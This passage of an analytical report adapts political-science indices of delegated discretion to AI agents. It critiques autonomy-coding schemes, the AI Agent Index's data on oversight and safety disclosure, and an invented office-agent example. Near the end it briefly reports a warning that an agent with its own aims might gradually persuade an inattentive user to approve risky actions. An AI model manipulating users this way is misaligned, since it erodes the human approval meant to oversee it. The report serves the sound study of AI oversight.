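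The act that created NASA in 1958 scores 0.51. The draft lottery act, which is shorter, scores about twice as high because it left a larger share of its own contents to the executive, with fewer kinds of constraint. The scores do not measure the total authority each act gave, so they do not show that the draft lottery gave the executive twice as much authority as the creation of a national space agency.

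The score also doesn't reflect how much the draft lottery mattered to the men who might be sent to war. A law whose only provision let an official choose the colour of a postage stamp, without constraints, would also score 1.00. If Congress had put the lottery power in a defence bill with 99 other provisions, none of which delegated anything, the president would have had the same power over the draft, but the score would have been at most 0.01.

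Measuring a share makes sense for Epstein and O'Halloran's purposes because they describe the decisions in any policy area as a pyramid. Basic questions, such as who should receive Social Security, are at the top, and details, such as when to post the cheques, are at the bottom. Congress makes some of these decisions and leaves the rest to the executive. The delegation ratio estimates the share left to the executive.

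But some provisions matter more than others, and laws vary in scope. Judging how much power an official holds would require knowing the subject of each delegating provision and how many people it affects, as well as the ratio.

### Divided government and changes over time

The best-known test of the theory concerns divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress. About 61 percent of the laws in the sample date from such periods. Epstein and O'Halloran used a regression to estimate how divided government relates to discretion, adjusting for the political views of the committee that handled the bill and for the complexity of the subject. They measured complexity in several ways, including the average number of hearings the committee held.

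Discretion was about 0.04 lower under divided government, a difference of a little over a fifth of the average score. In the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, an equivalent change would be rewriting about five of the 24 delegating provisions so that they no longer delegated anything.

Laws on more complex subjects gave more discretion, whichever measure of complexity was used. So did laws from committees whose political views differed from those of their party as a whole, as the theory predicted. A typical difference between laws in any one of these factors (one standard deviation) went with a difference in discretion of about 0.02.

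These results support the theory, since a measure that was pure noise would be unlikely to produce all three. But they don't prove that divided government causes Congress to delegate less, because Congress may legislate on different subjects when the president is from the other party, and controlling for the number of hearings only roughly adjusts for such differences. A difference of 0.04 is also hard to interpret unless equal steps on the index represent roughly equal amounts of discretion.

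Average discretion was relatively high in the 1960s and low in the 1980s, with a downward trend over the whole period. The share of provisions that delegated authority stayed fairly constant, so the decline came from constraints, which became more varied. Epstein and O'Halloran suggest that as government grew more complex, legislators enlisted interest groups, courts and other officials to help them watch over agencies. This may be right, but longer laws could also explain part of the increase in variety.

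### Counting kinds or counting uses

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), carries out some EU laws, and national authorities carry out others, so researchers score the constraints on each separately. The EU version of the American index has 12 categories of constraint. None covers limits on appointments, compensation or direct oversight. The EU version also distinguishes between cases where legislators or other executive bodies must act and cases where they may.

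Franchino and colleagues compare this approach with another that counts how often a law uses constraints:

constraint variation ratio = kinds of constraint present / 12

constraint frequency ratio = total number of constraints / number of major provisions

The first formula, the variation ratio, assumes that legislators choose from a fixed set of tools and that each tool they use restricts the whole law. The second, the frequency ratio, assumes that legislators can attach as many constraints as they like to particular powers. Franchino and colleagues call these the toolbox perspective and the design perspective. If a law requires consultation before five separate decisions, the variation ratio counts one constraint and the frequency ratio counts five.

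They calculated both ratios for two collections of major EU laws, 158 from 1958 to 1993 and 276 from 1985 to 2016. In the older collection, the correlation between the ratios was 0.70 for constraints on the Commission and 0.44 for constraints on national authorities. In the more recent collection, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.38. A law's rank on one measure is therefore a poor guide to its rank on the other, especially for national authorities.

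Some of the disagreements are very large:

| Law | Kinds of constraint | Variation ratio | Frequency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two directives on the training of nurses and midwives | 1 | 0.08 | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| Regulation 1316/2013, on a fund for infrastructure | 7 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Directive 2013/36, on banking | 7 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

The nursing and midwifery directives set detailed requirements, such as minimum hours of training, for qualifications to be recognised in other countries. These all fall into one category, rulemaking requirements, so the variation ratio is only 1/12. But the frequency ratio is high because the directives are short and contain many requirements.

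Regulation 1316/2013 has the opposite pattern. It contains seven kinds of constraint on the Commission but uses each only about once in a fairly long text. The choice of ratio would greatly affect a discretion index. For example, if half the regulation's provisions delegated authority, the formula r(1 − f) would give about 0.21 with the variation ratio and 0.46 with the frequency ratio.

The variation ratio was higher than the frequency ratio in 56 percent of laws for the Commission and 67 percent for national authorities.

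### The case for each ratio

Franchino and colleagues prefer the frequency ratio. They argue that repeated use of a constraint shows that legislators want more control, as with the two duties to consult in the regulation on transport charges.

They also point out that the variation ratio is coarse. It can take only 13 values, and it took only eight in their data because no law had more than seven kinds of constraint. Each additional kind adds about 0.08, whether the law has 20 provisions or 500. An additional use of a constraint usually adds less than that to the frequency ratio, because 92 percent of the laws have more than 12 major provisions. For the same reason, a coding mistake usually changes the frequency ratio less than the variation ratio.

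The argument about repeated use is convincing, but the argument about mistakes is less so, because the frequency scores of long laws may also lie closer together, and then even a small error could change their ranking. The variation ratio can withstand some of these mistakes, an advantage that Franchino and colleagues don't give much weight to. A coder who overlooks one of five consultation requirements gets the frequency ratio wrong but the variation ratio right.

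Another problem with the frequency ratio is that its denominator includes provisions that delegate no authority. Directive 2013/36 has 551 provisions and uses constraints only 22 times, which gives a ratio of 0.04. Franchino and colleagues think 0.58 probably overstates how far the directive's drafters wanted to constrain national authorities, but 0.04 could understate it. If only 20 provisions delegated authority, 22 constraints might be enough to restrict every one of them. The number of constraints per delegating provision would be more informative.

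The toolbox perspective treats constraints as applying to a whole law, and some do. An expiry date, for example, can end every power in a law, however many there are. The frequency ratio counts that date once and divides it by the number of provisions, so the same expiry date appears weaker in a longer law. Variety can also matter because a careless or self-interested decision that passes one check may fail another. Duties to consult, report and respect a spending limit may therefore offer more protection than three separate duties to consult the same committee.

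Political scientists have tried other ways to measure discretion. Huber and Shipan (2002) treated longer statutes on a given topic as a sign of tighter control. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2020) trained software on hand-coded EU laws to identify constraints automatically.

Gastinger and Heldt (2022) separate constraints on a whole law from constraints on particular powers, which may be the best compromise. Franchino and colleagues illustrate this with Regulation 233/2014, which set up a programme for development cooperation. The programme's 2020 end date applied to everything in the regulation, so coders need to record it only once. Legislators could revoke the Commission's power to adopt certain measures in four areas of cooperation. If they had kept this right in only two of the areas, the Commission would have had more freedom, so coders should record the right separately for each area.

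The same distinction would fix the problem with public hearings in the trade example. Suppose the act's original seven constraints apply to all of its powers, while the hearings requirement applies only to the new one. Each of the 24 old powers then keeps half its discretion, and the new power keeps 6/14, or about 0.43. The sum divided by 60 provisions is about 0.207, slightly above the original 0.203. The score now rises when the president gains a power, but coders have more chances to disagree because they must decide which constraints apply to which provisions.

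## Has anyone coded AI agents feature by feature?

A search of arXiv, an online repository of research papers, found no study that applies a statutory discretion index to AI agents. One may exist elsewhere, since lawyers and political scientists often publish in other places.

Legal scholars have approached the subject through agency law, which governs what one person may do on another's behalf. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that instructions to an AI agent will always be incomplete, so the agent will have to interpret them and exercise discretion. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), a delegate's actual authority includes whatever it reasonably understands its instructions to imply. The article mentions the example of an AI agent that buys a ticket to Japan after its user asks it to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. Someone coding this agent's permissions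 could record that it may spend money, and how much, but neither entry would show whether it had authority to buy the ticket.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a 1989 article by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast on administrative arrangements and the political control of agencies. This citation is a thin link between the paper and Epstein and O'Halloran's field.

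The closest method comes from Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, who scored AI agents by reading their source code.

### Five attributes in the code

An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, which passes the model's output to tools and determines when to involve a person. Cihon and colleagues inspected this software to measure "decision autonomy", the ability of an AI system to carry out decisions without human oversight.

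They worked with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. Its developers provide ready-made parts and default settings, and other developers use these to make their own applications. The coding scheme has five attributes. Actions and environment describe an agent's possible impact, and the other three describe oversight. Each attribute has three grades:

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
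|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools for specific actions | Can run code, which permits arbitrary actions |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container protects the host computer | Access to both the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Developers fix the agents' interactions in advance | Interactions are flexible but must end | Interactions have no set end |
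| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about when to stop | Agents never consult the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Suppose a museum builds an agent to answer visitors' questions. If the agent can only chat, it gets the lowest grade for actions. Adding a tool that searches the museum's catalogue raises it to the middle grade. If the agent can also write and run code, it gets the highest grade, because code can do almost anything software can do.

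The museum can run that code in a Docker container, which separates it from the rest of the computer. A faulty program in the container can't directly damage the museum's files, but by default it can still reach the internet. The agent would need further limits to get the lowest grade for environment.

Impact and oversight roughly correspond to the delegated authority and the constraints in Epstein and O'Halloran's formula. The match isn't exact, because the scheme counts a container under impact even though it limits the agent. Cihon and colleagues also grade how strong each constraint is, whereas statute coders record only whether it is present.

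Coders assign the grades by looking for particular settings. AutoGen has a setting for human input with three values, "always", "terminate" and "never", which match the three grades. Coders grade orchestration by checking whether the developer has capped the number of rounds or automatic replies, and actions by checking whether the developer has switched off code execution.

These rules are easy to follow, but a setting can be misleading. An agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but it may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. It would then get the lowest grade even if its user was away. An application can also contain one agent that talks to the user and many others that work without any human input.

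The scheme leaves out how specific the agent's goals are, how it interacts with other agents and what happens when it fails, because these depend partly on the model or the deployment. Its main advantage is that researchers can score an agent without running it, which makes scoring cheap, avoids harm during testing and could let them monitor large numbers of open-source agents.

### How far the raters agreed

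Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications and agreed on a grade for each attribute. Five were the most popular, measured by stars from users on the code-hosting site GitHub. Cihon and colleagues chose the other five for their significance. The sample was tiny compared with the more than 2,300 GitHub projects that depended on AutoGen at the time.

Agreement across all the attributes was 0.64, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Cihon and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it varied a great deal between attributes:

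| Attribute | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Observability | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |

Actions were the hardest to code because AutoGen's settings don't determine everything an application can do. The application's developer may have written custom tools or added a second framework. If the museum's developer wrote a tool that issues refunds, for example, a coder who looked only at AutoGen's settings would miss it.

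The environment was hard to rate for a similar reason, since an agent in a restricted environment may still reach other systems by sending them requests. When rating observability, the raters had trouble distinguishing logs that help a developer find bugs from information that lets a user see what the agent is doing.

The kappa for actions may understate how well the raters agreed. Eight of the ten applications got the highest grade and two got the middle one, so the raters would often have agreed by chance. If they used the grades in about these proportions, two raters would have agreed by chance 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a kappa of 0.30 means that they actually agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation for orchestration, where the grades are more evenly spread, gives about 80%. The raters may therefore have disagreed about actions only slightly more often than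 about orchestration.

A kappa of 0.30 is still a serious problem, because it means the grades for actions are a poor guide to how these applications differ. What an agent can do is central to how much authority it has. For a discretion index for agents, coders would need to identify every kind of decision an agent may make, which is probably harder than choosing one of three grades.

The overall kappa is also higher than the average kappa for the five attributes, about 0.54, probably because pooling the grades gives the raters credit for agreeing on differences between attributes. For example, they agree that nearly all the applications can run code and that all of them keep some record of what they do. The separate kappas are more informative for comparing applications.

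### Adding up the grades

Cihon and colleagues didn't combine the grades into a single score. The totals below are this report's own and count lower, middle and higher autonomy as 0, 1 and 2, for a maximum of 10.

| Application | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human in the loop | Observability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen Studio | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Sibyl System | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
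| Letta | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Langflow | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-Academic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Composio | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Dream Team | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| AutoTx | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| h2oGPT | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| GraphRag_Ollama | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The grades follow the published table. According to the paper's text, no application scored "lower" on observability, but five have that score in the table. The statement makes sense if it means that no application lacked logs.

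GPT-Academic scores 7 and Composio 6, even though GPT-Academic always consults its user and Composio never does. GPT-Academic scores higher because its interactions have no set end and its users have a poorer view of what it is doing. Most people comparing the two applications' authority would probably care more about whether a person can intervene, but the total gives that question the same weight as the other four.

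The four applications that score 8 have two profiles. AutoGen Studio and Sibyl System have to stop eventually but provide only logs. Letta and Langflow can continue indefinitely but give users dashboards or explanations. The tie depends on treating one step in orchestration as equal to one step in observability, which ordinal grades don't justify.

Without weights, the grades rank fewer than half of the 45 possible pairs of applications. In 18 pairs, one application is at least as high as the other on every attribute and higher on at least one. In two pairs, the applications have identical grades. In the other 25, each application is higher than the other on at least one attribute. Even GraphRag_Ollama, with 2 points, isn't clearly below Letta, because Letta's users can see more of what it does.

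Adding the grades also ignores how they affect each other. Cihon and colleagues describe impact as depending on how actions and environment interact. A chatbot that can only talk would get 2 points for running on an unprotected computer, even though it could do nothing to it. Epstein and O'Halloran's formula avoids this problem by multiplying, so a law that delegates nothing scores zero whatever its other features.

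Some of the consensus grades are debatable too. Cihon and colleagues report that Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama each have one agent that involves a person and others that don't. Under their coding rules, such a mix gets the middle grade for human in the loop, but Dream Team got the highest grade and GraphRag_Ollama the lowest. With middle grades, their totals would be 5 and 3 instead of 6 and 2.

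AutoGen Studio and Composio are platforms on which users build applications that vary in autonomy, so a grade for the platform doesn't show how much authority any particular user has handed over. Cihon and colleagues suggest that future studies separate platforms from finished applications.

They also conclude that default settings matter, because most developers kept the ones AutoGen supplied. Composio was an exception and consistently ran code outside the protective container that AutoGen uses by default. But the coding rules give the highest grade for environment when the container is switched off, and seven of the ten applications got that grade, so developers may have kept this default less often than the others.

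### Every search or every click

Cihon and colleagues describe two agents that can't be ranked using their three grades. One needs a person's approval only after it has tried several search tools, while the other needs approval after each mouse click. They ask which is more autonomous and suggest that the answer may depend on which kinds of action require approval.

The searching agent has more autonomy because it takes more steps without its user, but it does not necessarily have more authority. It may run ten searches without changing anything, whereas an agent can pay for a holiday with a single click. If that agent consults its user only after the click, the user cannot prevent the payment.

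A better scheme would record approval separately for each kind of action, and whether it comes before or after the action. Gastinger and Heldt similarly separate constraints on a whole law from constraints on particular powers. But coders would have to make more judgements about actions, the attribute they agreed on least.

### Profiles on four dimensions

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also avoid a single level. They grade each agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, using a scale for autonomy that they adapted from SAE's driving levels.

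Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive and affect its environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it with a matrix of how much the agent can change and what kind of environment it acts in. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the physical world only through people who act on its output.

| What the agent can change | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
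| Nothing, it only observes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A substantial amount | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Almost everything | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The first row fixes the problem with the chatbot on an unprotected computer, because an agent that can't change anything scores zero in every environment. The rest of the matrix depends on strong assumptions. For example, an agent with almost complete control of a simulation gets the same grade as one that can make small changes to the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the values as heuristics and accept that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

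An agent with low goal complexity pursues one simple goal, while an agent with higher goal complexity divides a difficult goal into many parts and balances them. At the top grade, an agent can set its own goals. Generality ranges from skill at a single task, such as one game, to skill at every kind of human cognitive task.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate the scheme with four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
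|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same grade for autonomy, but AlphaGo can affect only a game, while Claude can operate a computer. Their profiles show this difference, which an autonomy level alone would leave out. Waymo's car is graded higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, so the profiles don't rank one above the other.

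The four dimensions don't measure authority equally well. Efficacy depends partly on the agent's tools and environment, so it changes when the owner grants or removes access. Goal complexity and generality mainly describe capability, which doesn't change with permission.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded the four systems themselves and explained each grade, but they didn't test whether other people would assign the same grades. Some boundaries look hard to apply, such as the one between a "minor" and an "intermediate" impact, which depends on how lasting and widespread the agent's effects are.

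### The AI Agent Index

The largest feature-by-feature record of agents is the AI Agent Index, a public database that, despite its name, doesn't compute a score. The first edition, published by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) in *The AI Agent Index*, recorded the components, uses and risk management of deployed systems. It covered 67 systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*. Developers had released documentation for 47 of them, but only 13 developers gave information about safety policies and five provided safety evaluations.

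The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers fewer systems in more detail. It records 45 fields for each of 30 agents, as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept prominent, general-purpose products that could choose tools and make changes on a computer. This leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally, so the index doesn't show how much authority AI agents have in general.

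Five of the fields concern autonomy and control: the agent's autonomy level, which actions need approval, how users can follow its work, how they can stop it, and what usage statistics they get. Other fields cover the agent's tools and any isolation from the rest of the computer. Most of these would help someone build a discretion index.

For the autonomy level, the Index uses the five user roles of Feng, who is also one of its authors. Many products get a range:

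| Agent | Autonomy level | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | L1 to L4 | For running commands, editing files and reading files outside its starting folder, unless the user turns on automatic approval |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2 to L4 | For sensitive steps, such as paying at a checkout |
| Perplexity Comet, a web browser | L4 to L5 | None comparable to ChatGPT Agent's, so it carries on once the user has started it |
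| HubSpot Breeze, for building business agents | L1 to L3 while someone designs an agent, L5 when events trigger it | Required by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it |

The approval field shows which actions need approval, and the level does not. Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent can both reach L4, but Claude Code asks for approval on files and commands, while ChatGPT Agent asks for it on purchases.

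Seven authors filled in the fields, and each handled certain fields across all the agents, which makes the entries easier to compare. A second person reviewed every entry, and they discussed 37 discrepancies among the 1,350 fields, or just under 3%. This rate isn't comparable to the kappas for AutoGen applications, because accepting someone's answer is easier than reaching the same answer independently. Most entries are also short descriptions, so two people could accept the same one and still disagree about what grade it deserved.

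### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and corrections from developers. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, about 17%. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives an earlier count of 198. The article also identifies 13 agents with "frontier levels" of autonomy, only four of which have disclosed safety evaluations.

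The gaps are much larger for safety. Of the 240 entries in the eight fields on safety and evaluation, 135 (56%) were empty. The share was 44% for chat agents, 60% for browser agents and 66% for business agents. Only Claude Code had information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in only one. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents published no internal safety results.

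Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter responded, but with substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Information about control is easier to find but still incomplete. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. The Index found no documented stop option for four others, including IBM's watsonx and HubSpot Breeze, even though they can work autonomously. They may still have one. The Index uses "None found" when its authors found no public information about a feature, and "None" when they confirmed that the feature is absent.

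A discretion index for AI agents would need to distinguish undocumented safeguards from missing ones. If coders counted every undocumented safeguard as missing, an agent could get a higher score just because its developer published less. Statute coders rarely face this problem, because Congress has to write its constraints into the text of the law.

The Index also describes the most capable version of a product that a customer could readily set up. Two companies that use HubSpot Breeze would share the same entry, even if one approved every action and the other let the agent run overnight. To score the authority each company had delegated, coders would need that company's configuration, which is rarely public.

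## Do levels and an index rank the same agents in the same order?

The user-role levels of Feng and colleagues and an index modelled on Epstein and O'Halloran's rank the three agents in the following example differently, and neither gets the order quite right. The example is invented because the comparison is easiest when every permission can be specified. A small firm of architects is choosing between three versions of an office agent. All three run on the same model, keep logs that the practice manager can read and have a stop button. They differ only in what the firm lets them decide and under what limits.

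### Three versions of an office agent

The firm's office work involves 20 types of decision. The table shows which of them each version may make.

| Types of decision | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting email, filing documents, booking meeting rooms, ordering stationery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduling meetings, answering routine enquiries, updating the contact list, reminding clients about unpaid bills | Yes | No | Yes |
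| Moving meetings, ordering couriers, paying suppliers, deleting old files, choosing repair contractors, invoicing clients, giving staff access to folders, updating the website | Yes | No | No |
| Approving holidays, hiring temporary staff, signing contracts, setting fees | No | No | No |
| Total delegated | 16 | 4 | 8 |

Coders also check for ten kinds of constraint, adapted from Epstein and O'Halloran's 14:

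- approval by the user
- approval by a second person
- a spending cap
- a time limit
- required consultation
- a period in which someone can cancel the decision
- a regular report to the firm's partners
- protected records
- a right of appeal
- a fixed procedure, such as getting three quotes

The list leaves out logs and the stop button because all three versions have them. Including them would lower every score by a sixth and leave the order unchanged.

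Version A has five of these constraints, and each applies to one type of decision. The practice manager must approve payments to suppliers. Courier orders have a spending cap, and A's authority to choose repair contractors ends in December. A must consult attendees before moving a meeting, and it may not delete clients' drawings. Version B has one constraint, a spending cap on stationery, and Version C has none.

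A is at level 4, because the manager is an approver whom it contacts only about payments. B and C are at level 5, because she can only watch them or stop them. The index multiplies the share of decision types delegated by one minus the share of constraints present:

A: 16/20 × (1 − 5/10) = 0.40

B: 4/20 × (1 − 1/10) = 0.18

C: 8/20 × (1 − 0/10) = 0.40

```
Level 5 |                 B                     C
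Level 4 |                                       A
        +---------+---------+---------+---------+---------+
        0        0.1       0.2       0.3       0.4       0.5
                         Discretion index
```

The levels rank B above A, while the index gives A more than twice B's score. B and C share a level, although C may make twice as many types of decision. A and C share a score, although A needs approval for payments and C never needs approval for anything.

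### Which ranking is right?

These three agents have an obvious order of authority, though agents with different powers and limits often don't. C may do everything B may do, without the cap on stationery, and may make four more types of decision. A may do everything C may do on the same terms, because A's constraints apply only to decisions that C can't make. A therefore has the most authority, followed by C and then B.

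A ranks last by level only because the manager has to approve its payments. If the firm stopped A from paying suppliers, she would have nothing left to approve, and A would rise to level 5 even though it had lost a power. This makes sense for a scale of autonomy, since A would then work without involving her, but it would mislead anyone who read the level as an amount of authority.

The index has a similar problem. Without payments, A would have 15 delegated types and four constraints, and its score would rise from 0.40 to 0.45 (0.75 × 0.6). The score would rise because removing payments also removes the approval rule, which restricted only payments but which the formula applied to all 16 types.

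In the original comparison, the index does better than the levels because it correctly puts B last. However, it wrongly gives A and C the same score, because A has twice C's share of delegated decisions but the formula halves A's score for its constraints. This tie is a coincidence of arithmetic, like the one between AutoGen applications with different grades, though it could be misread as showing that the two versions have equal authority.

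### How many decisions is a constraint worth?

Because the index multiplies the range of an agent's decisions by a term for the limits on them, it fixes how much a change in one counts relative to a change in the other. For version A, removing one kind of constraint adds 0.08 to the score, while delegating another type of decision with no new constraint adds 0.025. Dropping the approval rule therefore raises the score as much as delegating just over three new types of decision. Dropping the duty to consult people about meeting times raises it by the same amount, though most firms would consider that a much smaller concession.

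The rate is very different for version B, where removing the spending cap adds only 0.02, less than half the 0.045 added by another type of decision. The formula gives constraints more weight for agents with many powers. That is reasonable if the constraints apply to everything an agent does, but A's cap applies only to couriers and B's only to stationery.

Nobody chose these rates deliberately, and they depend partly on how many kinds of constraint the coders put on their list. If the coders had kept all 14 of Epstein and O'Halloran's categories, and none of the versions had any of the extra four, A would score 0.51 and C would still score 0.40. These scores are in the right order, but only because the longer list includes four categories of constraint that none of the versions has.

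The coders could just as easily have used a shorter list. If they had merged the user's approval and the second person's approval into one category, leaving nine categories, A would still have five constraints, and its score would fall to 0.36, below C's. C would then rank above A, even though A has all of C's powers and eight more.

Franchino and colleagues encountered this issue with two categories of constraint in European law, one for cases where another executive body must act and one where it may. Software had trouble telling them apart. Merging them would solve that problem, but it would change a measure that counts the kinds of constraint in a law, though not one that counts how often the law uses constraints.

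### Dividing decisions more finely

The list of decisions is at least as hard to settle as the list of constraints. Coders could count "ordering stationery" as one type of decision, or as five by separating paper, pens, envelopes, printer ink and folders. Splitting it lengthens the list from 20 types to 24 and gives each version four more delegated types, even though none of the agents can do anything new.

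Version B's score rises from 0.18 to 0.30 because it now has 8 of 24 types instead of 4 of 20. A's score rises only from 0.40 to about 0.42 because it already had most of the list. The table shows what happens when the coders divide other decisions into five instead.

| Decision divided into five | Who may make it | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Ordering stationery | A, B and C | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
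| Paying suppliers | Only A | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Setting fees | Nobody | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The index correctly ranks A above C if the coder divides payments into separate types, but it reverses them if the coder divides stationery orders instead. Dividing "ordering stationery" into 13 types would even put B above A, with scores of 0.45 for B and about 0.44 for A.

These changes are large compared with the effects that political scientists look for. Dividing stationery orders into five raised B's score by 0.12, three times the 0.04 difference that Epstein and O'Halloran found between divided and unified government. If coders divided some agents' decisions more finely than others', the inconsistency could easily hide a real difference in authority.

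Laws raise the same question of how to count powers. Epstein and O'Halloran discuss the Line Item Veto Act, which let the president cancel individual spending items and certain targeted tax benefits until the Supreme Court overturned it. A coder could count this as one power to cancel, as two powers, or as a separate power over every item in the budget. Epstein and O'Halloran avoided much of this uncertainty because the same editors had divided all the laws they studied into provisions.

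No neutral publication summarises the permissions of office agents. The company that sells an agent usually writes the menu of permissions, so it could influence the score by changing the menu. To make its agent look tightly restricted, it could list 20 more things the agent may not do, such as selling the building. Version A would then have 16 delegated types out of 40, and its score would fall from 0.40 to 0.20 even though it had lost no powers.

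Franchino and colleagues treat the number of provisions in a law as one of the choices legislators make in designing it. This seems reasonable for a legislature, which is unlikely to draft a law to improve its score. It is riskier when the organisation being scored also writes the list of provisions, because it could choose how many to include with its score in mind.

The best remedy is probably to settle on one list of decision types before scoring any agents, and to list two decisions separately only if a firm might sensibly allow one and forbid the other. Few firms would let an agent buy pens but not envelopes, so buying stationery would count as one type. A firm might well allow payments to regular suppliers but forbid payments to new ones, so those would count as two. Coders would still disagree about some cases, but the rule would prevent the more absurd divisions.

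The levels don't have this problem, because the manager is still an approver for A and an observer for B and C no matter how finely anyone divides the stationery.

### One approval or sixteen

So far, A needs approval only to pay suppliers. Suppose the manager now requires A to get her approval before making any of its 16 types of decision, even filing a document. C can still make eight types of decision without approval, so it now has more authority to act by itself, although A may propose more types of decision.

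The original formula gives both arrangements the same score because A has five of the ten kinds of constraint either way. A therefore stays at 0.40, tied with C.

Counting how often each constraint is used makes a large difference. In the first arrangement, A has five constraints, each used once, so the constraint frequency ratio is 5/20 = 0.25. When approval covers all 16 types, approval is used 16 times and the other four constraints once each, so the ratio is 20/20 = 1.

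| | Counting kinds | Counting uses |
|---|---|---|
| A, approval for payments only | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A, approval for all 16 types | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When the manager approves only payments, counting uses ranks the agents in the correct order of A, C and B. A's score falls by 0.04 with each type of decision she adds. It ties with C at six types and drops below C at seven.

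The score of zero understates A's discretion, however, because A still chooses which contractor to recommend and what to write to a client, and its draft may shape the manager's decision. In Epstein and O'Halloran's sample, the highest constraint ratio was about 0.85, so constraints never reduced the original index to zero.

The score can become negative. If the firm added a spending cap to A's stationery orders, there would be 21 constraints for 20 types of decision, and A's score would be −0.04. Franchino and colleagues assume that the number of constraints in a law lies between zero and the number of provisions. This assumption can easily fail for an agent, because a single payment may need approval, have a spending cap and require three quotes.

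The levels reflect the extra approvals better than the original index does, because A would fall to about level 1, like the payment agent whose clerk approves every step. But a smaller change, such as requiring approval for deleting files as well as for payments, would leave A at level 4.

### A payment that nobody can reverse

The number of decisions an agent may make also doesn't show how much harm it could do. Suppose the firm changes version C so that, instead of booking meeting rooms, it pays suppliers by bank transfers that nobody can reverse. Booking the wrong room would make two people move, while paying a forged invoice may lose the firm thousands of euros.

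Giving C the firm's bank account changes neither its score nor its level. C still has authority over 8 of the 20 types of decision, with no constraints, so its score remains 0.40. The manager still only observes, so C remains at level 5.

Weights are the obvious solution. Coders could give each type of decision a weight based on what is at stake, then calculate the delegation ratio from the weights:

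weighted delegation ratio = total weight of delegated types / total weight of all types

If paying suppliers has a weight of 10 and everything else has a weight of 1, the total is 29. C's weighted ratio is 8/29, or 0.28, if it books rooms, and 17/29, or 0.59, if it pays suppliers. The table shows the scores with this weight and with a much larger one. It uses the original way of counting constraints, with approval for A's payments only.

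| | No weights | Payments weighted 10 | Payments weighted 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.12 | Below 0.01 |
| C, booking rooms | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| C, paying suppliers | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

In this example, any weight above 1 for payments produces the same order, but the scores depend almost entirely on the weight. A weight of 1,000 isn't absurd if a bad payment could cost 20,000 euros and a bad room booking wastes 20 euros of somebody's time. But the index then records little more than whether the agent may pay suppliers, because the other 19 types of decision barely affect the score.

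Constraints need weights too. In the table, A's constraints halve its score, even though only one of them affects payments. Applying each constraint only to the power it restricts would be better, as with the hearings requirement in the trade act. Suppose A's four minor constraints each leave 90% of the discretion over the decision concerned, and payments have a weight of 10. If the manager's approval leaves A no discretion over payments, its score is 0.50. If she approves everything without looking, A in effect decides on payments, and its score is 0.85.

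The version of C that pays suppliers scores 0.59, so whether it ranks above or below A depends on how much discretion over payments A keeps when they require approval. The two agents tie if A keeps about 24%. No configuration file contains that share, and it could change over time. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent with its own aims might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

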